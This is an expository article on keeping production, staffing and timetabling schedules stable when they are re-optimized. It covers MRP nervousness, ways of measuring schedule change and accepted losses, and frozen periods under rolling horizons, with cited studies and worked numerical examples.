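# Keeping schedules stable when re-optimizing: methods, costs and what the accepted losses show

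## Why organizations keep schedules they could improve

Scheduling means deciding what happens when, and which people, machines or vehicles do it. A planner can use a computer to do this by writing the task as an optimization problem. The variables are the decisions to be made, such as how many units to make in week 3 or which ship patrols in week 7. The constraints are the rules a schedule must satisfy, such as the capacity of a machine or the legal length of a shift. The objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, usually cost. A program called a solver then searches for the best values of the variables and returns a schedule.

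On large problems, the solver often stops before proving that its schedule is the best possible. As it searches, it tracks the cost of the best schedule found so far and a lower bound, which no schedule's cost can fall below. If these are 140 and 133, the best possible schedule costs at most 7 less than the one found. This difference is the optimality gap, which solvers usually report as a percentage (here 5%).

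Organizations that use optimization to plan often turn down better schedules. When something changes after they publish a plan, they solve the problem again with the new data, which is called re-optimization. They then reject the best answer because it departs too far from the baseline schedule, the one already in use. In *Optimization and Persistence*, Brown, Dell and Wood (1997) counted such departures among the most common sources of complaint about optimization in their years of building planning systems for companies and the US armed forces. Managers would tell them, "We have committed ourselves to decisions based on prior model advice."

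In one case, the US Coast Guard's First District used a program to assign 16 cutters (patrol ships) to weekly duties over a quarter while keeping transit hours low. In summer 1994, after the district had published its schedule, one cutter's three-week period out of service was pushed back by three weeks. The program's new schedule made 52 major changes, each adding or removing a week of patrol, and affected 11 of the 16 ships. A second version of the program, which penalized departures from the published schedule, made only 11 major changes, five of them to the delayed ship. Its plan used no more than the original schedule's 570 transit hours. The plan with 52 changes may have needed fewer than 570, so this doesn't quite show that stability added no transit time.

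### Planning on a rolling horizon

Most organizations plan several periods ahead, carry out the first period, then plan again with one more period added at the end. This is called a rolling horizon. Meistering and Stadtler (2015) give the usual reason, which is that the firm can revise later decisions once it knows actual demand and has better forecasts. In the 1990s, the cereal maker Kellogg ran a 20-week production model every Sunday morning for a plan that began the next day.

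Unless the model includes the previous plan, each run starts afresh, and the new plan can differ from the old one almost everywhere. Frequent or large changes of this kind are called nervousness. *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* (Federgruen and Tzur, 1994) distinguishes two causes. In the "revised data effect", the plan changes because costs or demand forecasts have changed between runs. In the "truncated horizon effect", extending the horizon can change the best decisions, including the earliest ones, even if the forecasts for periods already in the plan stay the same.

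A small lot-sizing problem, in which a factory decides how much of its one product to make at a time, shows how the horizon alone can do this. Each production run costs 50 to set up, whatever its size. Holding a unit in stock costs 1 per period, and customers take 20 units each period. A batch that covers *k* periods of demand therefore costs 50 + 10*k*(*k* − 1), or 50, 70, 110 and 170 for one, two, three and four periods.

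| Periods in view | Cheapest plan (batch sizes in order) | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 110 |
| 4 | 40, 40 | 140 |
| 5 | 40, 60 or 60, 40 | 180 |
| 6 | 40, 40, 40 | 210 |

With three periods in view, the factory should make all 60 units in period 1. Suppose a fourth period comes into view before production starts. The best plan is now to make 40 units in period 1 and 40 in period 3, at a cost of 140. The first batch has shrunk by a third, although no forecast was revised. If the factory keeps the first batch of 60 and adds a batch of 20 in period 4, it pays 160, about 14% more. The extra 20 is its accepted loss, which is how much worse the stable plan is, on the original objective, than the best plan available with the same information.

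A smaller problem appears in the five-period row, where two plans tie. The solver might choose either one, so it could change the first batch back to 60 with no benefit to the factory.

In a case this simple, looking further ahead prevents the jump from 60 to 40. With demand steady at 20, a first batch of 40 is among the best choices for every horizon of four periods or more, so a factory that looked four periods ahead from the start would never have planned 60. Federgruen and Tzur generalized this using what they call a forecast horizon, which is long enough that nothing happening after it can change the first decisions in the optimal plan. In their numerical study, the shortest such horizon usually spanned only a few orders, particularly when costs or demand varied a lot. Their result covers a single product with no capacity limit, and they knew of no exact procedure for when capacity is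 limited.

Looking further ahead, though, brings in the forecasts that planners know least about. Kellogg also had a strategic version of its model, which looked 18 months ahead. When planners changed distant demand estimates for only a few products, the recommended production shifted across months, plants and products, and managers found the model too "nervous". To correct this, the model was changed to optimize only five months at a time. It optimized months one to five, fixed month one, then optimized months two to six, and so on.

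On the model's own objective, such a plan can at best equal the full 18-month optimum, but managers preferred it. The model had no term for shelf life, and Brown and colleagues note that the shorter planning horizon kept it from building up stocks of perishable food many months early. The plan may well have been better for the warehouse, even though it scored worse on that objective.

### Nervous systems in the 1970s

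Planners faced the problem on a large scale when factories adopted material requirements planning (MRP). *An Investigation of Alternative Dampening Procedures to Cope with MRP System Nervousness* (Ho, 1986) cites a count of more than 1,000 major manufacturers with such systems by 1975. An MRP system starts from a master schedule of finished products and uses each product's list of components to work out which parts the factory needs. It subtracts the stock on hand, groups the remaining requirements into lots, and schedules each order early enough for the part to be made or delivered on time. Every run repeats this calculation for every level of assembly.

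Early complaints were about orders that kept changing. In 1975, L. D. Peterson described an open order that grew in week 1, shrank in week 2, grew again in week 3 and disappeared in week 4. D. C. Steele's article "The nervous MRP system" gave the problem its name the same year. Steele used it to mean "excessive changes to low-level requirements" when the master schedule changed little. In 1977, Mather listed scrap, late suppliers, engineering changes and record errors among the causes, but mostly blamed "sophisticated mathematical routines for calculating lot-sizes" rather than customers changing their minds.

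According to Ho, when the official system produces more rescheduling messages than planners can handle, the planners might start to ignore them. They would then have to chase shortages and pay for overtime and repeated setups, and an informal system would replace the official one.

Planners have had an exact method for finding the cheapest lot sizes, the Wagner–Whitin method, since 1958. Carlson, Jucker and Kropp reported in *Less Nervous MRP Systems* (1979) that industry had made little use of it, and that people often blamed its extreme sensitivity to changes in forecasts. They proposed including the cost of changing the schedule in the calculation. Others preferred rules of thumb that set each order without looking at later periods.

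Federgruen and Tzur argued that this second response was a mistake, because a schedule built with a rule of thumb also changes when the data are revised. The rule's one apparent advantage is that a new forecast for period 6 does not change the orders before period 6. An exact method can do the same at lower cost by fixing those earlier orders and optimizing the rest.

In *Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System*, Greenwood (2001) tracked 2,020 purchased parts through 15 consecutive weekly schedules at Hamilton Sundstrand, an American aerospace manufacturer. The company produced two schedules for the same parts. Its buyers used one that stayed close to actual requirements, while most suppliers received one that lumped requirements together, up to 17 weeks' worth for the cheapest parts.

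| | Buyers' schedule | Suppliers' schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts with at least one change | 86% | 82% |
| Changes per part per week | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Average size of a change, in weeks of demand | 6 | 21 |

Lumping made changes rarer and much larger. Some extreme parts inflate the figure of 21 weeks. Without the tenth of parts with the largest changes, it falls to seven weeks of demand, which is still enough to exhaust the inventory of a supplier who holds a month of stock. The data cover one company over one autumn and winter, but they fit Mather's diagnosis. An earlier failure at the same firm fits it too. Managers had cut the number of people who could alter work orders and retrained the rest, with no noticeable improvement. The automatic weekend run was making many more changes than people were.

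### Who has already acted on the plan

Greenwood gives an example of how such a change affects a supplier. The factory needs 100 pieces of a part in week 5, 225 in week 8 and 195 in week 10, and the supplier's schedule shows a single order for 520 in week 5. Then the factory loses some stock and needs 5 pieces at once. The lumping rule now starts counting from week 1, so the supplier sees an immediate order for 105. It ships the 75 it has and rearranges its own production to make the other 30. The 75 pieces cover the shortage and most of the week 5 requirement, so the next schedule no longer includes the urgent order. The supplier is left holding 30 pieces that the factory doesn't need yet.

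Hamilton Sundstrand's suppliers blamed schedule changes for about half of their late deliveries. When the company checked, it found that between a quarter and a half of newly late parts each week had not been due on the previous week's schedule.

*Revisiting Rescheduling* (Li and Disney, 2017) reproduces a similar record from another firm. In week 1 the firm told its supplier to expect an order of 2,160 units for week 3. A week later it raised that forecast to 5,940, and the confirmed order was for 5,400. Between weeks 1 and 2, its forecast for week 8 also went from zero to 7,020. Suppliers buy materials and schedule labour based on such forecasts, so they have to rush production or delivery when an order grows at short notice and are left with the stock when it shrinks.

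Suppliers aren't the only people who rely on a published schedule. Leus and Herroelen, in *A branch-and-bound algorithm for stable scheduling in single-machine production systems*, point out that firms also use it to book key staff and equipment, make agreements with subcontractors and promise delivery dates to customers. Even starting a job earlier can be impossible, because its parts and tools arrive on the date in the old plan. They say the same restriction applies to timetables for university courses, sports fixtures, railways and airlines.

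Most of these costs are missing from the objective that the solver minimizes, partly because they are hard to express in money. Li and Disney found no established cost function for nervousness in the literature. Inderfurth (2024), in *Analytical Planning Stability Research*, considers nervousness much harder to value than poor customer service, and so treats stability as a third measure of a planning system, alongside cost and service level. Another reason is that someone else often bears the costs. A supplier may have no way to measure what a changed order cost it or to charge the customer for it directly, although Li and Disney say the supply chain has to absorb the cost somewhere.

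Brown and colleagues add another reason, which is that modellers write most of the papers, usually about new or trial systems, while the problem tends to appear only after a system has been in use for a while. By then most modellers have dealt with it by fixing some variables at their old values, and Brown and colleagues write that "everybody does it but nobody admits it."

### A question about the optimum

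Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing for its highest attainable value. A planner might stop at a schedule that is good enough, even when a better one is available. Operations researchers have had a version of this idea since at least 1961, when Abraham Charnes and William Cooper suggested adding constraints to define which regions are "good enough". Managers who keep last month's schedule instead of switching to a cheaper one appear to be doing something similar, often with large sums at stake. Does their willingness to give up performance for stability show that people can do without the optimum?

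When an organization keeps a schedule that its solver could improve, the reason may be only that the solver left out the cost of changing it. In the lot-sizing example, the factory that keeps its batch of 60 gives up a saving of 20. If it has already bought material for 60 units, and cancelling a third of the order would cost it 30, keeping the batch is cheaper. If cancelling would cost 5, the factory has passed up a net saving of 15, and its choice needs another explanation.

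## Measuring how much a schedule changes and how much performance is lost

The simplest way to compare a new schedule with the baseline schedule is to count the decisions that differ, as the Coast Guard's planners did with weeks of patrol. Researchers call each of these differences a perturbation. Suppose every decision is a variable *x* that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no, such as whether worker 4 does task 7 on Tuesday. If *x* is the old value and *x′* the new one, the number of perturbations is

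Σ (*x′* − *x*)²

because each term is 1 if the answer has changed and 0 if it hasn't. *A Variational Quantum Algorithm for Multi-Skill Project Scheduling* (2026) includes this sum in a model for assigning staff, on the grounds that workers expect predictable plans. The formula has an odd consequence. Moving task 7 to Wednesday changes two answers (no longer Tuesday, now Wednesday), while dropping the task changes only one, so a move counts for twice as much as a cancellation.

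Measuring how much a schedule changes requires deciding what counts as a change. For university timetables, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (Meier, Stidsen and colleagues, 2026) counts a course that leaves its previous time period but ignores a change of room. *Rescheduling of identical parallel machines under machine eligibility constraints* (2003) counts jobs that move to a different machine. *SLAB* (Zhang, Kannan and Zhang, 2026), which studies factories that build room-sized modules for apartment towers, counts an operation once if it moves to another station and once more if its start moves by more than an hour. Because an operation can count twice, a solver not set up to limit changes made 163 of them on average in one test, with only about 132 operations left to schedule.

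Counting changed decisions suits those that people experience as kept or broken, such as a day off or a room booking, but it doesn't measure how far each decision moved. Under the one-hour threshold, a start that slips by 61 minutes counts the same as one that slips by three days.

### Start times and sequences

In machine scheduling, most measures of distance go back to Wu, Storer and Chang (1993), in *One machine rescheduling heuristics with efficiency and stability as criteria*. They added up how far each start time had moved:

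Σ |*s′* − *s*|

where *s* is a job's old start time and *s′* its new one. This suits a workshop that has booked staff, tools or deliveries for particular hours. On a single machine, their search methods made schedules much more stable with little or no increase in makespan, which is the time at which the last job finishes.

The formula gives starting an hour early the same weight as starting an hour late. Geiger (2010), in *On the comparison of plans*, objects that the two often cause different amounts of trouble. An early start needs parts and tools sooner than planned, whereas a late one may cause no extra organizational work. Any delay to the finished job is already counted in the original objective. Lin and colleagues had made the same distinction in 1994 by counting only earlier starts, Σ max(0, *s* − *s′*).

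Leus and Herroelen, by contrast, forbid earlier starts and give each job its own penalty per hour of delay, so an hour's delay to an important job can count four times as much as an hour's delay to another job. Their penalty covers both trouble in the workshop and late delivery to the customer. An analyst who uses it alongside an objective that already penalizes lateness would therefore count some of the same harm twice.

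Sometimes the order of jobs matters more than their timing. If a conveyor belt carries parts in a fixed sequence, the whole line can run an hour late without much trouble, but one part can't overtake another. Watatani and Fujii's 1992 measure suits this case because it is based on pairs of operations that have swapped order. It excludes any delay that keeps the sequence intact, however long.

Geiger's own proposal adds the time left before execution, on the argument that telling suppliers and customers about a change takes time. Each shift gets a weight that shrinks with distance from the present:

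Σ *I*ᵈ |*s′* − *s*|

Here *d* is the time from now until the earlier of the two starts, and *I* is a number between 0 and 1. Because *d* uses the earlier start, a job moved from next month to tomorrow gets nearly full weight. The planner sets *I* by stating how much less a change matters with more notice. If a change matters 20% less for each five-day week of notice, *I* is the fifth root of 0.8, or about 0.956 per day, and a change four weeks away has 41% of the weight of an immediate one. When *I* is 1, the measure equals the total shift of Wu, Storer and Chang. Planners may not know these percentages, and Geiger left testing the measure on real scheduling problems to later work.

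An invented example shows how much results can differ between these measures. A machine does four two-hour jobs, which start at hours 0, 2, 4 and 6. For the last column, the weight falls by 20% per hour.

| Revision | Changed starts | Total shift (hours) | Earlier starts only (hours) | Swapped pairs | Time-weighted shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every job starts an hour late | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
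| Jobs 1 and 2 trade places | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Jobs 3 and 4 trade places | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Job 4 goes first | 4 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 10.1 |

Three of the four revisions have the same total shift. Of those three, the one-hour delay changes the most start times but swaps no pairs, so a planner could rank it worst or best depending on which measure they use. Only the time-weighted measure distinguishes a swap now from one in four hours.

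### Quantities, and who gets the changes

In production planning, the natural measure is the total change in order quantities, Σ |*q′* − *q*|, where *q* and *q′* are the old and new orders planned for the same product and period. This suits a supplier who buys material by the unit. It works less well across a whole product structure, because it counts a bolt the same as an engine. Greenwood avoided this at Hamilton Sundstrand by converting each change into weeks of demand. There is still no agreed standard. Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1988) treated measurement as a research problem in its own right in *Measuring Master Production Schedule Stability Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, and *An improved metric for measuring multi-item multi-level schedule instability under rolling schedules* later argued that no existing measure was comprehensive.

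*When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines planning volatility as the sum of differences between each period's order and the previous period's order. The formula looks like a measure of schedule change, but it measures variation from one period to the next rather than revisions to the plan. A factory that always planned to make 60 units, then none, then 60 again, and did exactly that, would have high volatility without ever changing its plan.

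All of these totals can hide who has to absorb the changes. *Robust personnel rostering* (Doneda, Smet and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that rearranges nurses' shifts when colleagues are absent and adds up the changes for each nurse and day. Calling in a nurse who is on reserve gets a lower weight than taking away a day off or changing a shift, because unexpected changes do more harm to nurses' personal lives. But ten equally weighted changes give the same total whether they fall on ten nurses or on one. Reporting the largest number of changes for any one person alongside the total would show the difference. For the Coast Guard's stable plan, the largest number for any one ship would be five out of 11.

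### A scale from 0 to 1

Raw totals are hard to compare between organizations, because a plan with 500 jobs has more to change than a plan with 20. According to Inderfurth, the usual solution goes back to Jensen's *Measuring and improving planning stability of reorder-point lot-sizing policies* (1993). This method divides the observed change by the largest possible change and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means nothing changed, and 0 means the plan changed as much as it could.

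What counts as a change still has to be settled. Setup-oriented stability considers only whether the plan has an order in a given period. Quantity-oriented stability considers the size of the order as well. Heisig and Fleischmann (2001), in *Planning stability in a product recovery system*, chose setups because adding or cancelling an order often takes a fixed effort, whatever its size. For *T* periods that appear in two successive plans, their measure is

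π = E[1 − (1/*T*) Σ |δ(*q*) − δ(*q′*)|]

where δ is 0 if the order is zero and 1 otherwise, and E means the average over many planning runs. In other words, π is the average probability that a planned setup decision survives the next run.

The earlier lot-sizing problem shows how the two kinds of stability differ. When a fourth period entered the planning horizon, the best plan for the first three changed from 60, 0 and 0 units to 40, 0 and 40. One of the three setup decisions changed, so setup stability was two thirds. The quantities changed by a total of 60 units, 20 in period 1 and 40 in period 3. If only the size of the first batch had shrunk, setup stability would have stayed at 1, and so would not have reflected the effect on a supplier who had already delivered material for 60 units.

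The scale understates change when orders are rare. If a firm orders once in 20 periods and moves that order by one period, only two of the 20 setup decisions change. The schedule's stability is 90%, even though the firm's only order has moved.

### Stability under common ordering rules

With a normalized scale, researchers could work out how stable an ordering rule is without simulating a particular factory. Inderfurth reviews the results for three rules. Under the (s,nQ) rule, when stock falls to the reorder point *s* or below, the firm orders just enough lots of size *Q* to bring it back above *s*. Under the (s,S) rule, the firm orders at the same point but brings stock up to *S*. Under the (R,S) rule, it orders up to *S* every *R* periods, regardless of how much stock is left.

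The table shows the lowest setup stability each rule can produce, looking one period ahead. Demand variability is the variance of demand divided by the square of its mean. A value of 0.25 means the standard deviation is half the mean, and 2.0 means it is about 1.4 times the mean.

| Rule | Lot size at which stability is lowest | Variability 0.25 | Variability 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (s,nQ) | One to two periods of forecast demand | 87% | 57% |
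| (s,S) | One period of forecast demand | 61% | 45% |
| (R,S) | None | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the (s,S) rule are low because the firm often plans orders that it then cancels. Suppose the forecast is 20 units per period, the reorder point is 30 and the firm orders up to 50. Stock after ordering is never above 50, so the plan always shows it falling to 30 or lower in the next period, which triggers another order. If demand is low enough that stock stays above 30, the firm cancels that order. A stability of 61% means that the firm cancels 39% of the orders it had planned for the next period. Ordering up to even slightly more than 50 raises stability, because a plan made just after an order no longer includes another in the next period.

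The firm orders in every period when lots are very small and rarely when they are very large. In both cases the setup pattern is easy to predict, and stability under either reorder-point rule approaches 100%. Inderfurth advises avoiding lots that cover between one and two periods of demand, unless they are especially attractive on cost.

Unlike setup stability, quantity stability under the (s,nQ) rule doesn't depend on the lot size, only on the demand distribution, and it is close to the lowest values for setup stability. Under the (s,S) rule it is even lower, except with extremely small or large lots. The (R,S) rule is perfectly stable for setups but not for quantities, because the size of each order depends on what customers bought since the previous one. It is still the most stable of the three, though Inderfurth notes that it lacks flexibility and that its cost-effectiveness is limited.

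De Kok and Inderfurth (1997) proved in *Nervousness in inventory management* that the reorder point has no effect on stability. Planners can therefore raise it, carrying more stock and serving customers better, without changing the sequence of orders.

These figures cover only the next period. Heisig's *Planning stability under (s, S) inventory control rules* (1998) extended the analysis of setups to every period in a longer horizon. With a long horizon and highly variable demand, the minimum under the (s,nQ) rule can fall to about 40%. All these results assume one product, one stage of production and a demand pattern that stays the same over time. Forecasts never change here, so all the instability comes from actual sales differing from the forecast. A real MRP system also has forecast revisions and several levels of parts, so these percentages don't predict its behavior.

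### Five schedules to choose from

The cost of stability has to be measured separately from stability itself. *A simple approach for assessing the cost of system nervousness* (Tunc, Kilic and colleagues, 2013) proposes comparing the costs of inventory strategies that fix order dates and quantities in advance, fix only the dates, or leave both open. The cost difference between the last two is what a firm would pay to remove setup changes. That amount may be more or less than the harm nervousness does.

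The same comparison works for single schedules. Suppose a machine breaks down and a planner finds five ways to revise the schedule, each losing the least performance possible for its number of changes.

| Schedule | Changes | Cost | Loss against E | Saving per extra change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 108 | 8 (8%) | – |
| B | 3 | 103 | 3 (3%) | 5 |
| C | 5 | 102.5 | 2.5 (2.5%) | 0.25 |
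| D | 6 | 101 | 1 (1%) | 1.5 |
| E | 11 | 100 | 0 | 0.2 |

The trade-off curve shows the lowest cost the planner can reach with at most a given number of changes. No schedule with fewer than two changes is feasible here, so the curve starts at two, with a cost of 108. The cost falls to 103 at three changes, 102.5 at five, 101 at six and 100 at eleven, and is constant between these points.

Schedule A solves the minimal perturbation problem, which asks for a feasible schedule with as few changes as possible. It is a poor choice unless changes are very expensive, since one more change would save 5. The savings are also uneven along the curve. A planner who saw the two extra changes from B to C save only 0.5 might stop there and miss the 1.5 that the next change saves.

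Most solvers won't produce such a table unless someone asks for it. A solver that minimizes only cost may return a schedule that costs 100 and makes 15 changes, even if another has the same cost and makes only 11. The planner can avoid this by solving twice, first for the lowest cost and then for the fewest changes among schedules that reach it. Without the second step, some of the changes that a more stable schedule avoids may not have lowered the cost anyway.

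### Comparing like with like

The accepted loss of schedule B is its cost minus the cost of E, or 103 − 100 = 3. Both costs must be calculated from the same information. If the old schedule cost 95 before the breakdown, B costs 8 more than the organization had expected, but the breakdown accounts for 5 of that. It is also misleading to compare B with the schedule that would have been best if the planner had known next month's orders, because the planner could not have chosen it. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulations by revealing actual demand only after a planning method has fixed its order.

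The constraints must match as well. If E relies on Saturday shifts that the staff contract forbids, its cost of 100 is irrelevant. Results can also reverse when the constraints change. Xu and colleagues compared a method that plans several periods together with a simpler one that plans each period in turn. The joint method was cheaper in several settings with long delivery times, but cost 7.6% more when capacity was tight. A loss measured with spare capacity may therefore be a poor estimate of the loss when capacity is tight.

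For plans on a rolling horizon, costs should include only what the organization carried out, as when Xu and colleagues add up the costs of executed orders. The total cost of a 20-week plan comes mostly from decisions that later planning runs may replace, so a plan with a lower planned cost can turn out more expensive in execution.

It is also best to report the costs of change separately from the loss. If each change costs the organization 1 in phone calls and overtime, B costs 106 in total and E costs 111, so B is cheaper and the loss seems to have disappeared. These totals are the right basis for a decision if the figure of 1 is a real cost. Often, though, it is only a number that someone chose to keep the solver from changing too much, and including it then hides what the organization gave up. Reporting that B has a loss of 3 and avoids eight changes lets readers apply their own cost per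 change.

Finally, the loss can't be more precise than the solver's results. Suppose the solver stopped at E with a lower bound of 98 on the cost. D costs 1 more than E, but it could cost as much as 3 more than the best possible schedule. The search for schedules with at most six changes may also have stopped early. If so, an undiscovered one may cost less than 101, in which case part of D's loss would come from the unfinished search rather than the limit on changes.

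Zhang and colleagues took orders of 50 modules, doubled one waiting time (as if concrete needed twice as long to cure) and gave a solver up to 30 seconds to re-plan each order. When each change carried a penalty equal to half an hour of makespan, the solver made about 30 changes per order and makespan rose by 1.1%. With no penalty, it made about 247 changes and makespan rose by 0.5%. The difference of 0.6 percentage points understates the loss from keeping schedules stable, because the solver hadn't proved any of its 20 unpenalized schedules optimal. A trained neural network re-planned the same orders with no increase in makespan, and compared with its schedules, the stable ones lost 1.1 points. When the penalty was doubled from one hour to two, the measured increase in makespan fell from 1.2% to 1.1%, which couldn't happen if every solution were optimal. On orders of 10 modules, the solver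 proved its schedules optimal, so small differences there are more trustworthy.

It also helps to decide beforehand how large a loss has to be to matter. Xu and colleagues required a difference of more than 1% of the reference cost, a threshold they chose for their own study. By that standard, D's loss of exactly 1% wouldn't count.

### Percentages of points and percentages of money

Many timetabling and staffing models minimize a points score instead of a cost. In the rules of the *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015), a shift that is one nurse short of the ideal number adds 30 points, and giving a nurse an unwanted shift adds 10. One more missing nurse therefore worsens a score of 300 by 10% but a score of 1,500 by only 2%, although the added shortage is the same. The percentage is undefined if the best roster has a score of zero.

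The percentage also depends on how the penalty points were set. If the organizers had set the penalty for a missing nurse at 60 points, the same two rosters would differ by a different percentage. Meier and colleagues point out that weighing students' wishes against lecturers' is a value judgment as well as a technical choice. The cost weights used by Xu and colleagues are not in any currency either, so their 7.6% is not a percentage of money.

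Percentages of money have a similar problem, since they depend on which costs the total includes. A loss of 3 on a cost of 100 is 3%, but it is only 0.3% if the total also includes 900 in fixed wages. The loss is 3 either way, and a manager can compare it with anything else that money could buy. A loss of 30 points can't be compared this way outside its own model, so it is more useful to say what got worse, such as one shift that is a nurse short or three nurses on shifts they had asked to avoid.

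## Freezing near-term decisions and choosing how often to replan

The most direct way to keep part of a schedule stable is to stop the solver from changing it. The planner fixes the decisions for the next few weeks, called the frozen period, at their old values and re-optimizes the rest. Many firms follow the frozen period with one in which a manager has to approve any changes the solver proposes. Beyond that, the solver can change anything. Planners call the boundaries between these periods time fences.

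To place the fences, a firm needs to know how much a change costs depending on how far ahead it is. *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling* (Lin, Krajewski and colleagues, 1994) estimates this from a product's list of components. In one example, 12 periods pass between planning the first purchase of materials and finishing the product. Changing the plan by one unit costs nothing if the change is more than 12 periods away, 3.65 if it is eight away and 10 if it is three away. The model allows no changes closer than that because the last stage of production has already begun.

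The formula for total cost combines these costs with those of setups, stock and the safety stock needed to get through the frozen period. When changes were expensive, the best frozen period was at least as long as the full 12 periods. When changes cost a tenth as much, freezing as little as possible was cheapest. The size of the forecast errors hardly affected the best length, because larger errors made long freezes more expensive by requiring more safety stock and short freezes more expensive by making the changes larger. The formula covers one product with unlimited capacity.

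The replanning interval also affects how much notice people get, because the guaranteed notice is the frozen period minus that interval. If a firm freezes six weeks and replans every two, four frozen weeks remain at each replanning. The planner leaves those alone and freezes two more, so no order changes with less than four weeks' notice. If the firm replanned only every six weeks, no frozen weeks would remain, and the new plan could change next week's orders. This explains an odd result in the work of Lin and colleagues: as changes became more expensive, the best frozen period kept growing, but the best replanning interval first grew and then shrank.

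Sales staff may want a short frozen period so that they can accept or change orders at short notice, while factory staff may want a long one. The firm therefore has to decide in advance who can break the freeze and for what reasons. Some exceptions are unavoidable, such as when a machine breakdown makes the frozen plan impossible to carry out. But when a good customer makes a late request, the frozen plan is still feasible, so the firm can choose whether to change it.

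### Freezing by period or by order

A firm can freeze a set number of periods or a set number of orders. Suppose the factory in the earlier lot-sizing example plans batches of 40 in periods 1 and 3, and customers take 30 units in period 1 instead of 20. That leaves 10 units for period 2, when the factory expects to need 20. If the factory froze only period 1, the solver will schedule another batch in period 2, at a setup cost of 50. Freezing the first order instead rules out another batch before period 3, so the factory will probably be 10 units short in period 2 and make them up in the next batch.

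Early batches of this kind are common when the freeze is short. Meistering and Stadtler found that factories using an ordinary rolling horizon cut short about half of their production cycles (a cycle is the time from one batch of a product to the next). The solver must plan to keep the safety stock intact, so higher demand than forecast can trigger a new batch even while the factory still has enough stock to serve its customers.

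### Known and uncertain demand

Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986), in *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, simulated five remedies for nervousness:

- freezing the schedule within the planning horizon
- adding a cost for each change
- holding safety stock
- forecasting beyond the planning horizon
- ordering components exactly as needed, instead of in larger lots

The experiments varied the lot-sizing method, the length of the horizon, the costs and the product structure. They left out uncertainty about demand and supply, so all the nervousness came from the moving horizon. Freezing and change costs did best under most conditions, while safety stock and exact ordering weren't worth what they cost. Leaving out uncertainty made this a harsh test for safety stock, which is meant to cover it.

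Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987), in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, varied the length of the frozen period, the length of the planning horizon and the method of freezing. Freezing up to half of the horizon changed production and inventory costs only slightly under a wide range of conditions, and freezing by order worked better than freezing by period. They, too, assumed that the planner knew future demand.

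Zhao and Lee (1993), in *Freezing the master production schedule for material requirements planning systems*, ran their simulation both with and without forecast errors. The simulated company made two products for stock, each with its own components, and lost the sale whenever it ran out. They measured horizons in ordering cycles, where one cycle is the usual time between orders.

| Change in the planning rules | Effect with known demand | Effect with uncertain demand |
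| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze a larger share of the horizon | Lower cost, fewer changes, same service | Fewer changes, but often higher cost and worse service |
| Plan eight ordering cycles ahead instead of four | Lower cost, fewer changes | Higher cost, more changes, worse service |
| Replan less often | Lower cost, fewer changes, better service | Lower cost, fewer changes, better service |

Freezing the whole horizon worked best when demand was known. When demand was uncertain, freezing the whole horizon by period gave the most stable schedule but the worst service, while freezing a quarter of it by period gave the best service. Freezing by order cost less than freezing by period in most cases.

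The first two rows differ between the columns because, with known demand, the plan changes only when the horizon moves forward, and the frozen decisions were already reasonable. In a factory with several levels of assembly, avoiding a change at one level also avoids changes to the components below it. With uncertain demand, many changes are made because of new information about what customers are buying. Freezing the plan prevents those changes, so the firm must hold more stock or accept more shortages.

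The extra stock can be large. Suppose forecast errors in different periods are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 units. The standard deviation of the total error is 20 units over four periods and 30 over nine. To have the same protection against shortages, a firm that freezes nine periods needs three times the safety stock of a firm that freezes one. If distant forecasts are less accurate than near ones, as Lin and colleagues assumed, it needs even more.

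Whether freezing the schedule leads to extra inventory or to shortages may depend on the firm's safety stock policy. Meistering and Stadtler cite 1994 simulations by Sridharan and LaForge, in which longer freezes generally raised inventory but did not greatly reduce the share of demand met from stock.

### Committing to order dates but not quantities

A firm can freeze one kind of decision for the whole horizon instead of freezing every decision for a few weeks. It might tell a supplier that it will order in weeks 1, 4 and 7, and set a target stock level for each of those weeks. If the target for week 4 is 70 units and 12 are left, it orders 58. The supplier can reserve time and transport for week 4 before it knows the size of the order.

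Tunc and colleagues concluded that firms can eliminate changes to order dates at little extra cost, but that eliminating changes to quantities is expensive. In *A comparison of non-stationary stochastic lot-sizing strategies*, Dural-Selcuk, Kilic and colleagues (2016) simulated 216 cases with one product over 24 periods, covering steady, seasonal, erratic and life-cycle demand. The table shows the average extra cost of deciding in advance, compared with the cheapest possible policy, which decides in each period whether to order and how much.

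| Standard deviation of demand, as a share of the mean | Only dates fixed | Dates and quantities fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 21.2% |
| All cases | 1.6% | 12.9% |

These are accepted losses in the strict sense, since every policy starts with the same forecasts. Fixing only the order dates adds little cost because the planner can still adjust each order's quantity for everything that has happened since the last one. If the quantities are fixed as well, errors accumulate until the end of the horizon, and in the worst case the extra cost reached about 60%.

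The fully flexible benchmark is also hard to compute. Two well-known shortcuts produce plans that cost 3.9% and 4.9% more than the optimum on average. A firm that uses one of these shortcuts might therefore save money by committing to order dates.

Dural-Selcuk and colleagues then let the planner recalculate the plan in every period and carry out only the first decision. The extra cost fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% for the method that fixes dates, and to 0.5% for the method that fixes both dates and quantities. But the firm is no longer committed to anything beyond the current period, so a supplier who received these plans would see dates and quantities change from one period to the next. The 0.5% is therefore not the cost of a completely stable schedule.

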